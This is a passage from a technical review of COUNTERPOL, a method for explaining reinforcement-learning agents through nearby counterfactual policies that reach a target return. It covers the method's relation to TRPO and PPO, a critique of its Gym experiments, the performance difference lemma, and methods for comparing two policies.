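and the same equation holds for q. A small change in a probability, divided by p(1−p), is the change in its log-odds. So each stage raises the log-odds of both probabilities by about 1/k, and the whole walk raises both by the same total. The original log-odds are −2.197 and 2.197. The return reaches 0.6 when both have risen by about 1.034, which gives p ≈ 0.238 and q ≈ 0.962. The average divergence of this policy from the original is about 0.050, or 8% more than necessary.

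Of the policies that reach 0.6, the one at the end of the walk is the nearest to the original if we reverse the KL divergence and measure from the new policy to the original. The reversed divergence is smallest when both log-odds rise equally, as they do at the walk's endpoint. It is 0.053 there, compared with 0.056 for the policy with 0.256 and 0.944. In this example, moving the pivot often enough therefore has the same effect as replacing the distance in the original question with its reverse. The match may not be exact when decisions affect later states, which they don't here because the coin agent makes only one decision per episode.

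The endpoint also depends on how the search takes its steps. If the pivot moves after every update, the KL term vanishes and COUNTERPOL becomes plain policy-gradient training. For a coin agent with one log-odds weight for each of the two situations, very small steps then lead to p ≈ 0.257 and q ≈ 0.943, which is almost exactly the nearest policy. The method does not guarantee this result, because the path depends on how the weights determine the probabilities, and a neural network would follow a different path.

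Finding how close the final counterfactual policy is to the original requires comparing the two directly, because the divergences of the stages don't add up to the total divergence. In the two-action example with k = 1, the divergence is 0.094 from 0.5 to 0.707 and 0.024 from 0.707 to 0.8. The unrounded values sum to 0.119, but the divergence from 0.5 directly to 0.8 is 0.223.

### The connection with ordinary training

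Policy-gradient training already used small steps from a moving reference before COUNTERPOL. A policy's rollouts show how to improve it in the states it now visits. If one update changes the policy too much, the agent may reach quite different states and perform worse. Trust region methods prevent this by limiting the KL divergence between successive policies.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, gave a theoretical reason for the limit. Let L(π) be an estimate of a new policy's return that assumes it visits the same states as the present policy π_i. They proved that

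$$J(\pi) \ge L(\pi) - C\,\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest advantage of any action, that is, the largest difference between the action's expected return and the policy's average in that state. The two sides are equal at π_i, so any policy that raises the right-hand side also raises the true return by at least as much.

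Using C as the penalty would make training extremely slow, because C is 39,600 times ε when γ = 0.99. Schulman and colleagues proposed TRPO, which instead maximises L while keeping the average divergence from the last policy below a fixed limit, set to 0.01 in their experiments with simulated robots. A similar method with a fixed penalty did well on two easier tasks but, unlike TRPO, failed to learn to hop or walk forward.

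Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a simpler successor. It uses the ratio of each taken action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The main version of PPO clips this ratio, so an update gains nothing by moving it more than, say, 20% from 1 in the direction that raises the estimated return. The paper compares clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping scored up to 0.82, fixed penalties scored between 0.62 and 0.72, and the best penalty that adjusted itself during training scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39.

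Deshmukh and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 connects COUNTERPOL with these methods. It uses the penalty form of a trust region update:

$$\pi_{i+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$$

**Theorem 4.1.** If the target is R_max, the maximum possible return in the MDP, then COUNTERPOL's objective with pivot π_i is equivalent to this update with λ = k.

*Proof.* No episode can have a return above R_max, so no policy's expected return can exceed it either. The gap |J(π) − R_max| is therefore R_max − J(π), and the objective becomes

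$$\arg\min_\pi \; R_{max} - J(\pi) + k\,D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi)$$

Since R_max is the same for every policy, removing it does not change which policy is best. Minimising −J(π) + k D_KL(π_i‖π) is the same as maximising J(π) − k D_KL(π_i‖π), which is the penalty form with λ = k. ∎

The theorem lets us read ordinary training as an upward counterfactual with the highest possible target. The argument also covers lower targets, because as long as the policy scores below the target, the gap is R_target − J(π), and its gradient does not depend on the target. With the same settings and random numbers, a search for a lander that scores 150 makes the same updates as a search for one that scores 100, until the search for 100 stops. An upward counterfactual from COUNTERPOL is therefore a checkpoint from further training with a KL penalty. By the same reasoning, a downward counterfactual is a checkpoint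 from training to minimize return.

The theorem doesn't show that the final policy is the closest one to the starting policy, π₀, that reaches the target return. After the pivot first moves, π₀ no longer appears in the objective, so the rest of the search doesn't measure or limit the distance from it. The theorem also doesn't show that the final policy explains anything. An agent trained from random weights to expert play fits the theorem's description of a counterfactual for the random policy, but the two would differ in nearly everything the agent does.

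The equivalence applies to the idealised update, not to every detail of the methods in use. TRPO uses a limit instead of the penalty, and L instead of J. Clipped PPO differs more. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty can reproduce clipped PPO's gradient exactly, but only if the coefficient varies between sampled actions, whereas COUNTERPOL uses the same k for all of them.

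Some choices that make no difference to a training method can also matter for an explanation. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for language models, relies on the guarantee of improvement holding for either direction of the KL divergence. For the coin agent, the direction determines which policy is nearest. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest adopting the more sophisticated ways that trust region methods choose the penalty. PPO's adjustable penalty, for example, doubles when an update moves the policy much further than intended and halves when it moves much less. This would probably reduce how much users have to tune k, but it controls the size of each step, not the distance from the original policy.

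Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting policy even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained language models and a robot-control model this way on new tasks, with a reward for success. They compared the results with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had a smaller KL divergence from their starting point. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient methods converge to the successful policy with the least divergence.

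In a smaller experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the nearest successful policy. A network had to label images of digits, and any digit of the same parity (even or odd) counted as a correct label, so many policies were equally successful. The network trained by reinforcement learning forgot less of an earlier task than one trained on arbitrary correct labels, but a network trained directly on the nearest correct labels forgot even less. Since forgetting closely followed divergence in this experiment, reinforcement learning had probably come near the closest solution without reaching it. These results make COUNTERPOL's answers more credible as approximations, but they concern success on a new task rather than an intermediate score on the old one.

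### Which states count

COUNTERPOL's KL estimate contains two approximations, both of which arise because a policy influences which states it visits.

Changing the weights can change the average divergence in two ways. The policy may act more or less like the pivot in the states it already visits, or it may visit different states, where the two policies agree more or less. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), which examines KL penalties in language-model training, separates the corresponding parts of the gradient. Differentiating the divergence directly gives the first part, and adding the divergence to the reward gives the second. COUNTERPOL computes only the first part. If an early burst of the lander's engine leads to a region where the new policy acts very differently from the pivot, the algorithm corrects the actions there but does not discourage the burst.

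Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the same omission in widely used software for training language models, where each word affects the ones that follow. They showed that penalties calculated step by step give a partial gradient at best. COUNTERPOL's penalty measures from the reference to the new policy but averages over what the new policy produces, whereas the usual divergence in that direction averages over what the reference policy produces. This combination does not give even a partial gradient of any of the usual divergences between whole sequences. The penalty pulls each action towards the pivot's choice, but its updates do not steadily reduce any standard distance between the two policies' episodes.

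Including the missing part might not improve the explanation, because the lander could reduce its average divergence by hovering for a long time in states where it acts just like the pivot. Large changes elsewhere would then add less to the average.

The other approximation is that states no longer count toward the distance once the new policy stops visiting them. Suppose an agent first turns left or right, and the original policy turns left with probability 0.9. In the room on the left, the original policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A new policy turns left with probability 0.1 and chooses evenly between the two actions in that room. The divergence inside the room is 0.368. This contributes 0.037 to an episode's total when weighted by the new policy's visits, but would contribute 0.331 if weighted by the original policy's visits.

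TRPO averages the distance between policies over the states visited by the policy before the update. Within one stage of COUNTERPOL, the pivot and the current policy are close and visit similar states, so it makes little difference which policy's states are used. Over many stages, the policy can gradually abandon whole regions where the original spent most of its time, and its actions there no longer count toward the distance. Measuring the final distance over the original's states would include those regions but omit any that only the new policy visits, so a careful comparison needs episodes from both policies.

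## What the experiments with this method showed

All the experimental evidence about COUNTERPOL comes from the paper that introduced it, which Deshmukh and colleagues presented as a poster at a 2023 workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference. They used five tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. They checked whether the search reaches its target and how many updates it needs on CartPole, Acrobot and Pendulum, and looked at what the new policies do differently on the lunar lander and the bipedal walker.

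The researchers trained the walker with PPO and the other agents with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler policy-gradient method that uses a second network to help estimate how good each action was.

### Reaching the target

In CartPole, the agent gets one point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. In Acrobot, it loses one point per step until the arm swings high enough, so −80 is better than −120. Pendulum returns are also negative, because each step has a penalty that grows as the pendulum leans away from upright.

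For each of these tasks, Deshmukh and colleagues saved three policies at different stages of training. They gave each policy three targets and ran each search with three random seeds, for 81 searches in all. The table gives averages over the seeds. "Updates" are outer updates, which are moves of the KL pivot.

| Task | Starting return | Targets | Returns reached | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 235.6 | 50 / 250 / 450 | 48.6 / 245.0 / 450.6 | 278 / 10 / 303 |
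| CartPole | 368.2 | 50 / 250 / 450 | 48.2 / 245.5 / 453.5 | 108 / 1,340 / 69 |
| CartPole | 500.0 | 50 / 250 / 450 | 56.4 / 246.0 / 452.1 | 833 / 721 / 557 |
| Acrobot | −146.7 | −120 / −100 / −80 | −119.5 / −100.5 / −80.6 | 44 / 31 / 18 |
| Acrobot | −89.0 | −120 / −100 / −80 | −119.1 / −99.9 / −80.6 | 62 / 38 / 6 |
| Acrobot | −84.3 | −120 / −100 / −80 | −120.1 / −99.8 / −81.6 | 117 / 26 / 9 |
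| Pendulum | −853.5 | −1000 / −750 / −500 | −996.9 / −773.5 / −507.9 | 1.3 / 15 / 175 |
| Pendulum | −792.6 | −1000 / −750 / −500 | −992.1 / −777.1 / −507.3 | 6 / 10 / 199 |
| Pendulum | −568.0 | −1000 / −750 / −500 | −997.6 / −764.9 / −501.0 | 113 / 22 / 6 |

Every average lies within the task's tolerance δ. The search worked for both raising and lowering performance, and with both weak policies and a perfect one as starting points.

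This is less impressive than it looks, because COUNTERPOL stops a search only when its own estimate of performance reaches the target. The table does show that the searches finish.

### How good the match is

Deshmukh and colleagues do not state whether the returns in the table come from new episodes or from the batches that ended the searches. The spread over the three seeds is smaller than δ in all 27 cases. This would have to be true if the returns came from the final batches, but it could also mean that the policies really were that accurate.

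A batch's average could be far from the true return where returns vary a lot. Suppose the lander's returns have a standard deviation of 100, which is plausible because a safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The average of ten episodes then has a standard error of about 32, while the tolerance is only 5. With a target of 100, a policy whose true return is exactly 100 would pass a check about 13% of the time, and one whose true return is still 50 would pass about 4% of the time. But the search checks at every update, so it has many chances to stop too early. If each update raised the true return by one point, about half of all searches would stop by the time the true return reached 63.

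Deshmukh and colleagues collected better evidence for the lander. They compared the returns of the original policy and its counterfactuals over 100 different surfaces and report that the counterfactuals reached their targets. Under the same assumption about the spread, an average over 100 landings has a standard error of 10, which is small enough to distinguish a return of 63 from 100 but not 90 from 100. For the walker, they show how the return converged on its targets during the search, but this result is more doubtful because each check used only two episodes.

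Other research gives reasons to distrust small batches. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) examined how an agent's reward changes as its weights change. The relationship looked very noisy when estimated from few samples, but smoother when estimated from many.

More samples do not fully solve the problem, because the true return can also change sharply between neighbouring policies. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found that popular training algorithms for continuous control pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, measured this spread for PPO agents that control four simulated bodies. They updated copies of a trained policy once, each with a different batch of data, and ran the resulting policies. The standard deviation of the returns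 was 106 for the four-legged Ant and 799 for a two-legged walker.

Jabs and colleagues then changed the training method, which reduced the walker's figure to 196 while its average return stayed comparable. So two policies can have similar returns even if a further update is much more likely to disrupt one of them. These tasks use different rewards from the Gym walker, so the numbers don't apply to it. But a counterfactual policy is whichever policy the search had reached when it stopped, and nobody has checked whether nearby policies have similar returns.

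### Do nearer targets need fewer updates?

Deshmukh and colleagues report an "intuitive trend" that the search needs fewer updates when the target is closer to the original return. The trend exists, but the number of updates rises with every increase in the distance to the target for only five of the nine starting policies.

Two of the exceptions come from Pendulum. The policy that scored −853.5 reached −1000 after 1.3 updates on average but needed 15 to reach −750, which was nearer. The policy that scored −792.6 also reached the farther target sooner, after 6 updates rather than 10, but that difference is too small to mean much with three seeds. In both cases, one target was above the policy's score and the other below it. A poor policy is unsurprisingly easier to worsen than to improve, so distance in return does not measure difficulty when the targets lie in opposite directions.

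The results for the CartPole policy that scored 368 are harder to explain. It took 108 updates to fall to 50 but 1,340 to fall to 250, even though a falling return has to pass 250 before it reaches 50. The two searches make the same kind of update until the estimated return comes within 10 points of 250. Most likely, the searches for 250 jumped from above 260 to below 240 between checks, then used most of their updates to get back into that range. The spread over the seeds is so small that all three must have taken more than 900 updates, so a single unlucky run cannot be the cause.

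The Acrobot searches starting from −146.7 show the same pattern in a milder form. The search for −80 took 18 updates, while the search for −120, which is closer to the start, took 44. The band around −120 is only five points wide, so a search can easily jump over it. A smaller step size might prevent this, but Deshmukh and colleagues do not list the step size among their settings.

If this explanation is right, the search may end with a policy much further from the original than necessary, as well as taking longer. When the search drops below 240 and climbs back, it has to undo or compensate for some of its earlier changes, and the algorithm has no step that removes the unneeded changes that remain.

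The perfect CartPole policy raises a similar doubt. It needed 557 updates to lose its first 50 points but, judging by the searches for lower targets, only about 164 more to lose the next 200 and 112 more to lose another 200. The start was probably slow because the early episodes didn't show which actions would make the pole fall. When every episode lasts the full 500 steps, the return from any given step onward is the same whichever action the agent takes. The updates are then mostly random, and some of the resulting changes may have nothing to do with the lower score.

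The long searches also took many steps. Each outer update used ten gradient updates of ten episodes each, so 1,340 outer updates used about 134,000 episodes, or about 33 million steps if episodes averaged 250 steps. By comparison, *A2C Agent playing CartPole-v1*, an agent from Stable-Baselines3, the software library that Deshmukh and colleagues used, reached a perfect score after 500,000 steps of training. On this estimate, making a good policy worse by a set amount took more than 60 times as many steps as training a perfect one from scratch.

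### What changed in the landings and the gait

Deshmukh and colleagues started from the lander that scores 50 and searched for policies that score 100, 150, 0 and −50. They drew the craft's path on three surfaces under each policy and described the differences.

| Policy | What they saw |
|---|---|
| Original (50) | slow start, a quick fall after half the distance, landing near the right flag |
| Target 100 | steady descent, landing slightly further left, between the flags |
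| Target 150 | steady descent that slows before landing |
| Target 0 | very fast start, free fall, landing outside the flags |
| Target −50 | landing still further to the right |

The researchers concluded that the original policy could improve by descending steadily and landing a little to the left. They also saw the lower performance targets as a way to make an agent unlearn a skill, in this case the slow start.

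The answers about raising performance are easy to understand, and an engineer could act on them. They are also consistent with each other, as expected if the search for a policy that scores 150 passes through policies that score about 100. But the researchers based their descriptions on landings on three surfaces, which they judged by eye. The policy that scores 100 differs from the original in at least two ways, its descent and its landing place, and they did not test how many of the extra 50 points came from each. The steadier descent might account for nearly all of them by preventing crashes, and the shift to the left might be a side effect.

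The walker's original policy knelt on its right leg and took strides with its left. At a target of 150, the new policy walked upright and faster. At a target of 50, it knelt more, dragged itself along slowly, and fell in one of the runs shown. Both results suggest that kneeling was a weakness, and the second suggests that more of it would lower the score.

Deshmukh and colleagues say that the new policies for both tasks look similar to the originals and keep their essential characteristics. That is debatable for the walker, since kneeling was the original gait's most distinctive feature and the walker no longer kneels under the policy for 150. A change that looks large on screen might still be small in KL divergence if slight shifts in many actions are enough to keep the body upright.

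### What they did not measure

Deshmukh and colleagues do not report the final divergence between any counterfactual policy and its original, though it could be calculated. They say that the method stays close to the original policy, and they support this with the appearance of the rollouts and the KL term in the objective. But that term limits only the distance from the latest pivot, and the pivot moved about 1,340 times in the CartPole search with a target of 250.

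Deshmukh and colleagues did not test on any task whether COUNTERPOL's policies are closer to the original policy than checkpoints from ordinary training are. That comparison would make the distances more useful. For the lander, an earlier checkpoint with a return near 0 and a later one with a return near 100 could be used to answer the same questions without a special algorithm. On CartPole, the saved policy that scored 235.6 is already close to the target of 250 set for the policy that scored 368.2. If COUNTERPOL's policy for 250 were much closer to the original than that checkpoint, this would be good evidence that the method works as intended. If it were further away, the checkpoint would be the better explanation.

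It also remains unknown whether repeated searches give the same explanation. The search reached the target with all three seeds, but Deshmukh and colleagues compared only returns and numbers of updates, not the policies. The update counts suggest that the searches can take very different routes. Going from −84.3 to −100 on Acrobot took a mean of 26.0 updates, with a standard deviation of 36.8. The only three whole numbers that fit those figures are 0, 0 and 78, so two searches finished before the pivot moved and the third needed 78 updates. From −568 to −1000 on Pendulum, one search must have needed 310 updates and the other two 30 between them. These searches may all have found much the same policy, but that would be surprising. If one lander learned to reach 100 by descending steadily and another by steering left, a user who saw only one of them would miss the other way of reaching that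 return.

Deshmukh and colleagues did not ask anyone to use the explanations. An obvious test would be to show people the original policy, with or without its counterfactuals, and ask them to predict its behaviour or choose a repair. Rachum and colleagues cite a survey which found that papers on explaining reinforcement learning seldom evaluate whether people understand or prefer the explanations.

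### Later criticism and use

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or used COUNTERPOL on another problem. Later researchers have studied related questions with other tools. For instance, *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts a different training algorithm, TD3, to search for small changes to the actions in a recorded run that would improve the outcome.

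Rachum and colleagues give the most detailed discussion of COUNTERPOL in a March 2026 review, which also covers SVERL-P and a method that scores each piece of training data by how far it pushed the policy towards a given action or a higher return. Those two methods divide credit among features or among training data, whereas users of COUNTERPOL have to work out which differences between the two policies matter. Deshmukh and colleagues did this for the lander by watching landings.

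Rachum and colleagues also warn that different initialisations may lead to different, equally small changes. However, COUNTERPOL always starts from a copy of the original policy. Its answers can still vary with the random episodes it samples, the step size and the timing of the pivot's moves. Users must also choose k separately for each task, so two users who choose different values may get different explanations of the same agent, with no rule for deciding which value is right.

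They propose replacing return with a measure of behaviour, which would solve one of the problems above. A computer can calculate the measure exactly, so the search cannot stop because of a lucky batch. They built a driving simulator, HighJax, and defined a collision measure from six situations in which turning or speeding up led to a crash two steps later. In their example, a counterfactual policy might show that cutting this measure from 0.7 to 0.1 requires slowing down more often when another car is close ahead.

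That example only illustrates what an answer could look like. If the measure were based on six situations, the smallest change that lowers it might correct the agent's actions in those six and leave the agent crashing in others.

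## Reading the difference between the two policies

COUNTERPOL outputs a second neural network that is as hard to read as the first, so users have to compare how the two act to get an explanation. Rachum and colleagues suggest subtracting the original policy's action probabilities from the counterfactual policy's in each state. For the lunar lander, this gives four numbers per state, and there are far more states than anyone could look through. Users therefore have to rank the states, watch a few well-chosen episodes, or replace both networks with something simpler.

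### Where the action probabilities moved

The simplest ranking of states needs only recorded episodes. The user runs both policies, saves the states they visit, and feeds every state to both networks. For each state, half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities is the amount of probability that has moved between actions. If the probability of firing the main engine rises from 0.2 to 0.5, that of doing nothing falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the others stay the same, the amount is 0.3.

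How often a state occurs matters as much as the size of the change. A change of 0.5 in a state that accounts for one step in 1,000 adds 0.0005 to the average over all steps. A change of 0.05 in states that account for 200 steps in 1,000 adds 0.01, or 20 times as much.

The lander almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the user has to group similar states, for example by height and by side of the landing pad. This takes judgement, since a group that is too broad can hide that the new policy brakes more on one side and less on the other.

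The resulting list shows where behaviour changed, but not which changes affected the return. Each weight in a network influences its output in many states, so an update that corrects the landing may also shift action probabilities early in the descent without improving the return.

### Dividing the change in return

To find out which changes affected the return, we need to know how much better or worse each action is than what the original policy usually does. Let V₀(s) be the expected return from state s onward under the original policy, and let Q₀(s, a) be the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the original policy. The advantage of the action is

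$$A_0(s,a) = Q_0(s,a) - V_0(s)$$

If the lander earns 30 points on average from some state onward, but 42 if it starts by firing its main engine, firing has an advantage of 12 in that state. The original policy's choices have an average advantage of zero in every state, because V₀ is the average of Q₀ over those choices.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these advantages account for the whole difference in return between any two policies. Their result, the performance difference lemma, is

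$$J(\pi_{cf}) - J(\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{cf}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_0(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The episodes come from the counterfactual policy, but the advantages are those of the original.

Most of the terms in the proof cancel. The advantage of an action at step t is the average of r_t + γV₀(s_{t+1}) − V₀(s_t). If we discount each of these expressions by γ^t and add them up over an episode of π_cf, every V₀ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves the return of the episode minus V₀(s₀). On average, the return is J(π_cf) and V₀(s₀) is J(π₀), since both policies start from the same distribution of states. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a longer step-by-step proof and the corresponding formula for episodes of fixed length.

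Grouping the sum by state gives each state's contribution to the change in return:

$$c(s) = n_{cf}(s)\sum_a \big[\pi_{cf}(a|s) - \pi_0(a|s)\big]\,A_0(s,a)$$

Here n_cf(s) is the expected number of visits to the state under the counterfactual policy, with later visits discounted. Subtracting π₀ does not change the result, because its average advantage is zero, but it shows that a state where the two policies agree contributes nothing, even if the counterfactual policy visits it more often. The credit for reaching that state goes to the earlier decision that led there.

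The lemma thus provides the breakdown that Rachum and colleagues find missing in COUNTERPOL. Its components are measured in units of return and add up exactly to the difference in return between the two policies. Deshmukh and colleagues cite Kakade and Langford's paper but do not use the lemma to interpret their policies.

Suppose an agent makes a single decision in one of two equally likely situations. The good action earns 10 points in the first situation and 1 point in the second, and the bad action earns nothing. The original policy takes the good action with probability 0.5 in both situations, so its return is 2.75. We want the nearest policy with a return of about 3.76.

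Extra probability in the first situation adds ten times as much reward as in the second. At the nearest policy, the divergence added per unit of extra probability, (p − 0.5)/(p(1 − p)), must therefore also be ten times as high in the first situation. The probabilities are then 0.70 and about 0.52, where these rates are about 0.95 and 0.095.

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the good action | 10 | 1 |
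| Probability of the good action, original policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the good action, nearest policy | 0.70 | 0.524 |
| Advantage of the good action | 5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of the bad action | −5 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to the change in return | 1.000 | 0.012 |

The first contribution is 0.5 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5) = 1, or about 99% of the gain. The second situation accounts for 11% of the probability that moved but only 1% of the gain. The original policy therefore scores 2.75 rather than 3.76 because it takes the good action too rarely when 10 points are at stake.

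The division is even more useful when the search has not found the nearest policy. A policy with probabilities of 0.66 and 0.92 also has a return of 3.76, but its average divergence from the original is 0.333 instead of 0.044. Ranking the situations by how much probability moved would put the second first, with 0.42 against 0.16, but by the lemma, 79% of the gain still comes from the first.

A reader can spot such unneeded changes by comparing each state's share of the divergence with its share of the gain. If the changes are small and the probabilities in every state can move freely, the two shares are about equal at the nearest policy. In the table's example, the first situation has 99% of both. In the wasteful policy, the second situation has 92% of the divergence but 21% of the gain, which suggests that much of the change there was unnecessary. This check would be useful with COUNTERPOL,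 because its search can leave unneeded changes in place.

### When decisions depend on each other

The division is less clear-cut when one decision affects how much another matters. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door always gives 4 points. The right door leads to a room where the agent chooses between an action worth 10 points and one worth nothing. The original policy goes left with probability 0.9 and, if in the room, chooses the 10-point action with probability 0.5, so its expected return is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.1. A changed policy goes left with probability 0.5 and chooses the 10-point action with probability 0.7, so its expected return is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5.

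The lemma attributes 0.4 of the 1.4-point gain to the door and 1.0 to the room. But the lemma holds for any two policies, so we can also start from the changed policy and calculate the loss from changing back. Then the door accounts for 1.2 points and the room for 0.2.

Both divisions are correct. Changing only the door choice would add 0.4, and changing only the choice in the room would add 0.2. The other 0.8 appears only when the agent enters the room more often and acts better inside it. The first calculation includes this joint gain in the room's share, and the second includes it in the door's. Splitting it equally, as the Shapley value does, gives 0.8 for the door and 0.6 for the room. A user who reports contributions should therefore say which policy was the starting point.

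We also need to count the new policy's visits, unless the change is so small that the original policy's visits are accurate enough. If we combined the original policy's advantages with its own visits here, the door would contribute 0.4 and the room only 0.2, and 0.8 points would be missing. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch.

The same mismatch can cause the search to overlook some states, because policy-gradient methods learn little about states they seldom visit. In Kakade and Langford's two-state example, training reduced the time spent in one state from 20% to as little as 0.00001%. Progress then stalled because the agent still had something to learn in that state but rarely visited it. A state's contribution may therefore be small because the search hardly explored it, even if the policy could still improve there.

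Neural policies also require estimates of the advantages. The most reliable method is to return the simulator to a state many times, try each action, and let the original policy finish the episode. This is slow when returns vary as much as the lander's probably do. The second network that A2C trains alongside the policy gives faster estimates, but they may be wrong. With either method, the contributions should add up to the measured difference in return. A large discrepancy would show that the estimates are poor.

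### Watching the policies side by side

Numbers for groups of states do not show what a landing looks like. Deshmukh and colleagues compared whole landings by eye, but once the two policies first choose different actions, the craft are in different places. A viewer then cannot easily tell a changed decision from the consequences of an earlier one.

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, had already addressed this problem for agents trained separately. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent play and checks at every step which action the other would choose. When the actions differ, the second agent plays on from that state for a few steps. The algorithm then restores the state where the agents disagreed and lets the first agent continue. Afterwards the agents swap roles.

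This produces many pairs of short clips, and the algorithm selects five of them. It scores each state by rescaling and adding both agents' estimates of how good that state is, then ranks each disagreement by the difference in score between the two final states. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but they end up in the same position, the disagreement ranks low.

Amitai and Amir compared these clips with HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that summarises each agent separately by showing states where its choice of action matters most. Two good agents may make the same choice in those states, which hides their differences. In the first experiment, 74 people watched pairs of agents play Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, and chose the better player. The three agents scored 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 on average. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreements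 were significantly more likely to choose correctly. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS often underrated the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

The second experiment is more relevant to counterfactual policies because it tested whether people could describe how agents differed. Forty-five people watched simulated cars that had learned from different rewards and judged, for instance, which car prioritized keeping its distance more. Disagreements led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS for only one of the two pairs of cars, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one car only in the bottom lane. People did not clearly prefer either method.

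*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way and also records the states each agent reaches a set number of steps later, to find out what the agents prefer.

These methods define a disagreement as a state in which the two agents choose different actions. In DISAGREEMENTS, each agent always takes the action it rates highest, and a minimal change to the policy may not alter any of those choices. For the coin agent, following the wrong coin is always the most likely action, both in the original policy and in the nearest one with a return of 0.6, so DISAGREEMENTS would find no differences. For such policies, the algorithm would have to look for large changes in action probabilities.

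In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied a task more like comparing a policy with its counterfactual. An agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and corrected its actions, and the system then proposed a new policy. The participant had to decide whether to accept it, knowing that an update could make the agent worse.

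The researchers analysed the results of 280 people in four groups:

| Group | What people saw after each update |
|---|---|
| Control | a notice that the agent had changed, with no choice to reject the update |
| Same context | both policies on the grid where the person had given feedback |
| Random context | both policies on a randomly chosen grid |
| Salient contrast | both policies on the grid where their scores differed most |

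Solomon and colleagues checked each decision against the policies' average scores on 18 grids. The salient-contrast group made significantly more correct decisions than any other group. The difference was largest for harmful updates, where this group was right 72.7% of the time and the same-context group 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. The comparison with the control group is weaker evidence about judgement, because that group's figure is how often the automatic updates helped.

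On the grid where the person had given feedback, the same-context group did best, though its lead over the control group was not statistically significant. Replaying a familiar situation therefore helped people judge that situation, but not the policy as a whole. People nevertheless rated the replay higher than salient contrast (5.06 versus 4.55) for showing clearly how their feedback had changed the agent.

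Neither Amitai and Amir nor Solomon and colleagues tested policies from a minimal-change search. In the 2025 study, every update came from a bank of policies trained with different preferences, such as a stronger or weaker aversion to lava, so the differences may have been easier to see. The participants also had to decide which policy was better. A COUNTERPOL user already knows that from setting the target return, and needs to know what changed. The best evidence on that question is the weaker result from the simulated cars.

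Still, the 2025 study suggests how to choose episodes. Its salient-contrast grids were those where the scores differed most, so a demonstration for a counterfactual policy could similarly start from the states that contribute most to the change in return. However, a single extreme case can mislead, because a policy that is better on average may do much worse on the grid with the largest difference.

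A language model can do some of the interpretation. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets a user ask how a trained controller for a set of water tanks compares with a simple on-off rule. One language model writes the rule as a program, the system simulates it, and another model explains the resulting plots. The same system could presumably explain plots of a counterfactual policy, but the user would still need to check even a fluent description against the two policies' actions.

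### Replacing both networks with simpler models

A user could also train a readable model to imitate each network and compare the two models, instead of selecting states or episodes. Researchers call this training distillation, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the readable model a surrogate model. A common choice is a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of questions, such as whether the craft is left of the pad.

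*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) shows how this can help. In a version of Pac-Man, eating a capsule makes the ghosts vulnerable for a while, and killing them then earns a large reward. Agents trained with PPO were reckless and ran into ghosts that were not vulnerable more often than agents trained with DQN, which learns the value of each action. Rules extracted from the two types of agent referred to ghosts about equally often, but the PPO rules rarely included whether a ghost was vulnerable. This is a good contrastive explanation, although the researchers had already noticed the recklessness by watching the agents, and the agents were trained with different methods.

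A distilled surrogate's errors may be larger than the difference it is supposed to explain. In *ReShap* (2026), decision trees matched the returns of two Ms. Pac-Man agents almost exactly, but achieved only 55.0% and 45.6% of the returns of two lunar lander agents. Logistic regression, which computes action probabilities from a weighted sum of the features, achieved 44.9% and 198.4%. If a counterfactual lander scores 100 and its tree achieves 55% of that, the tree scores 55, hardly more than the original lander's 50. Comparing two such trees could easily miss the improvement or show differences that don't exist between the networks. A tree that gives only one action per state would also miss any change that leaves the most likely action the same, as with the coin agent.

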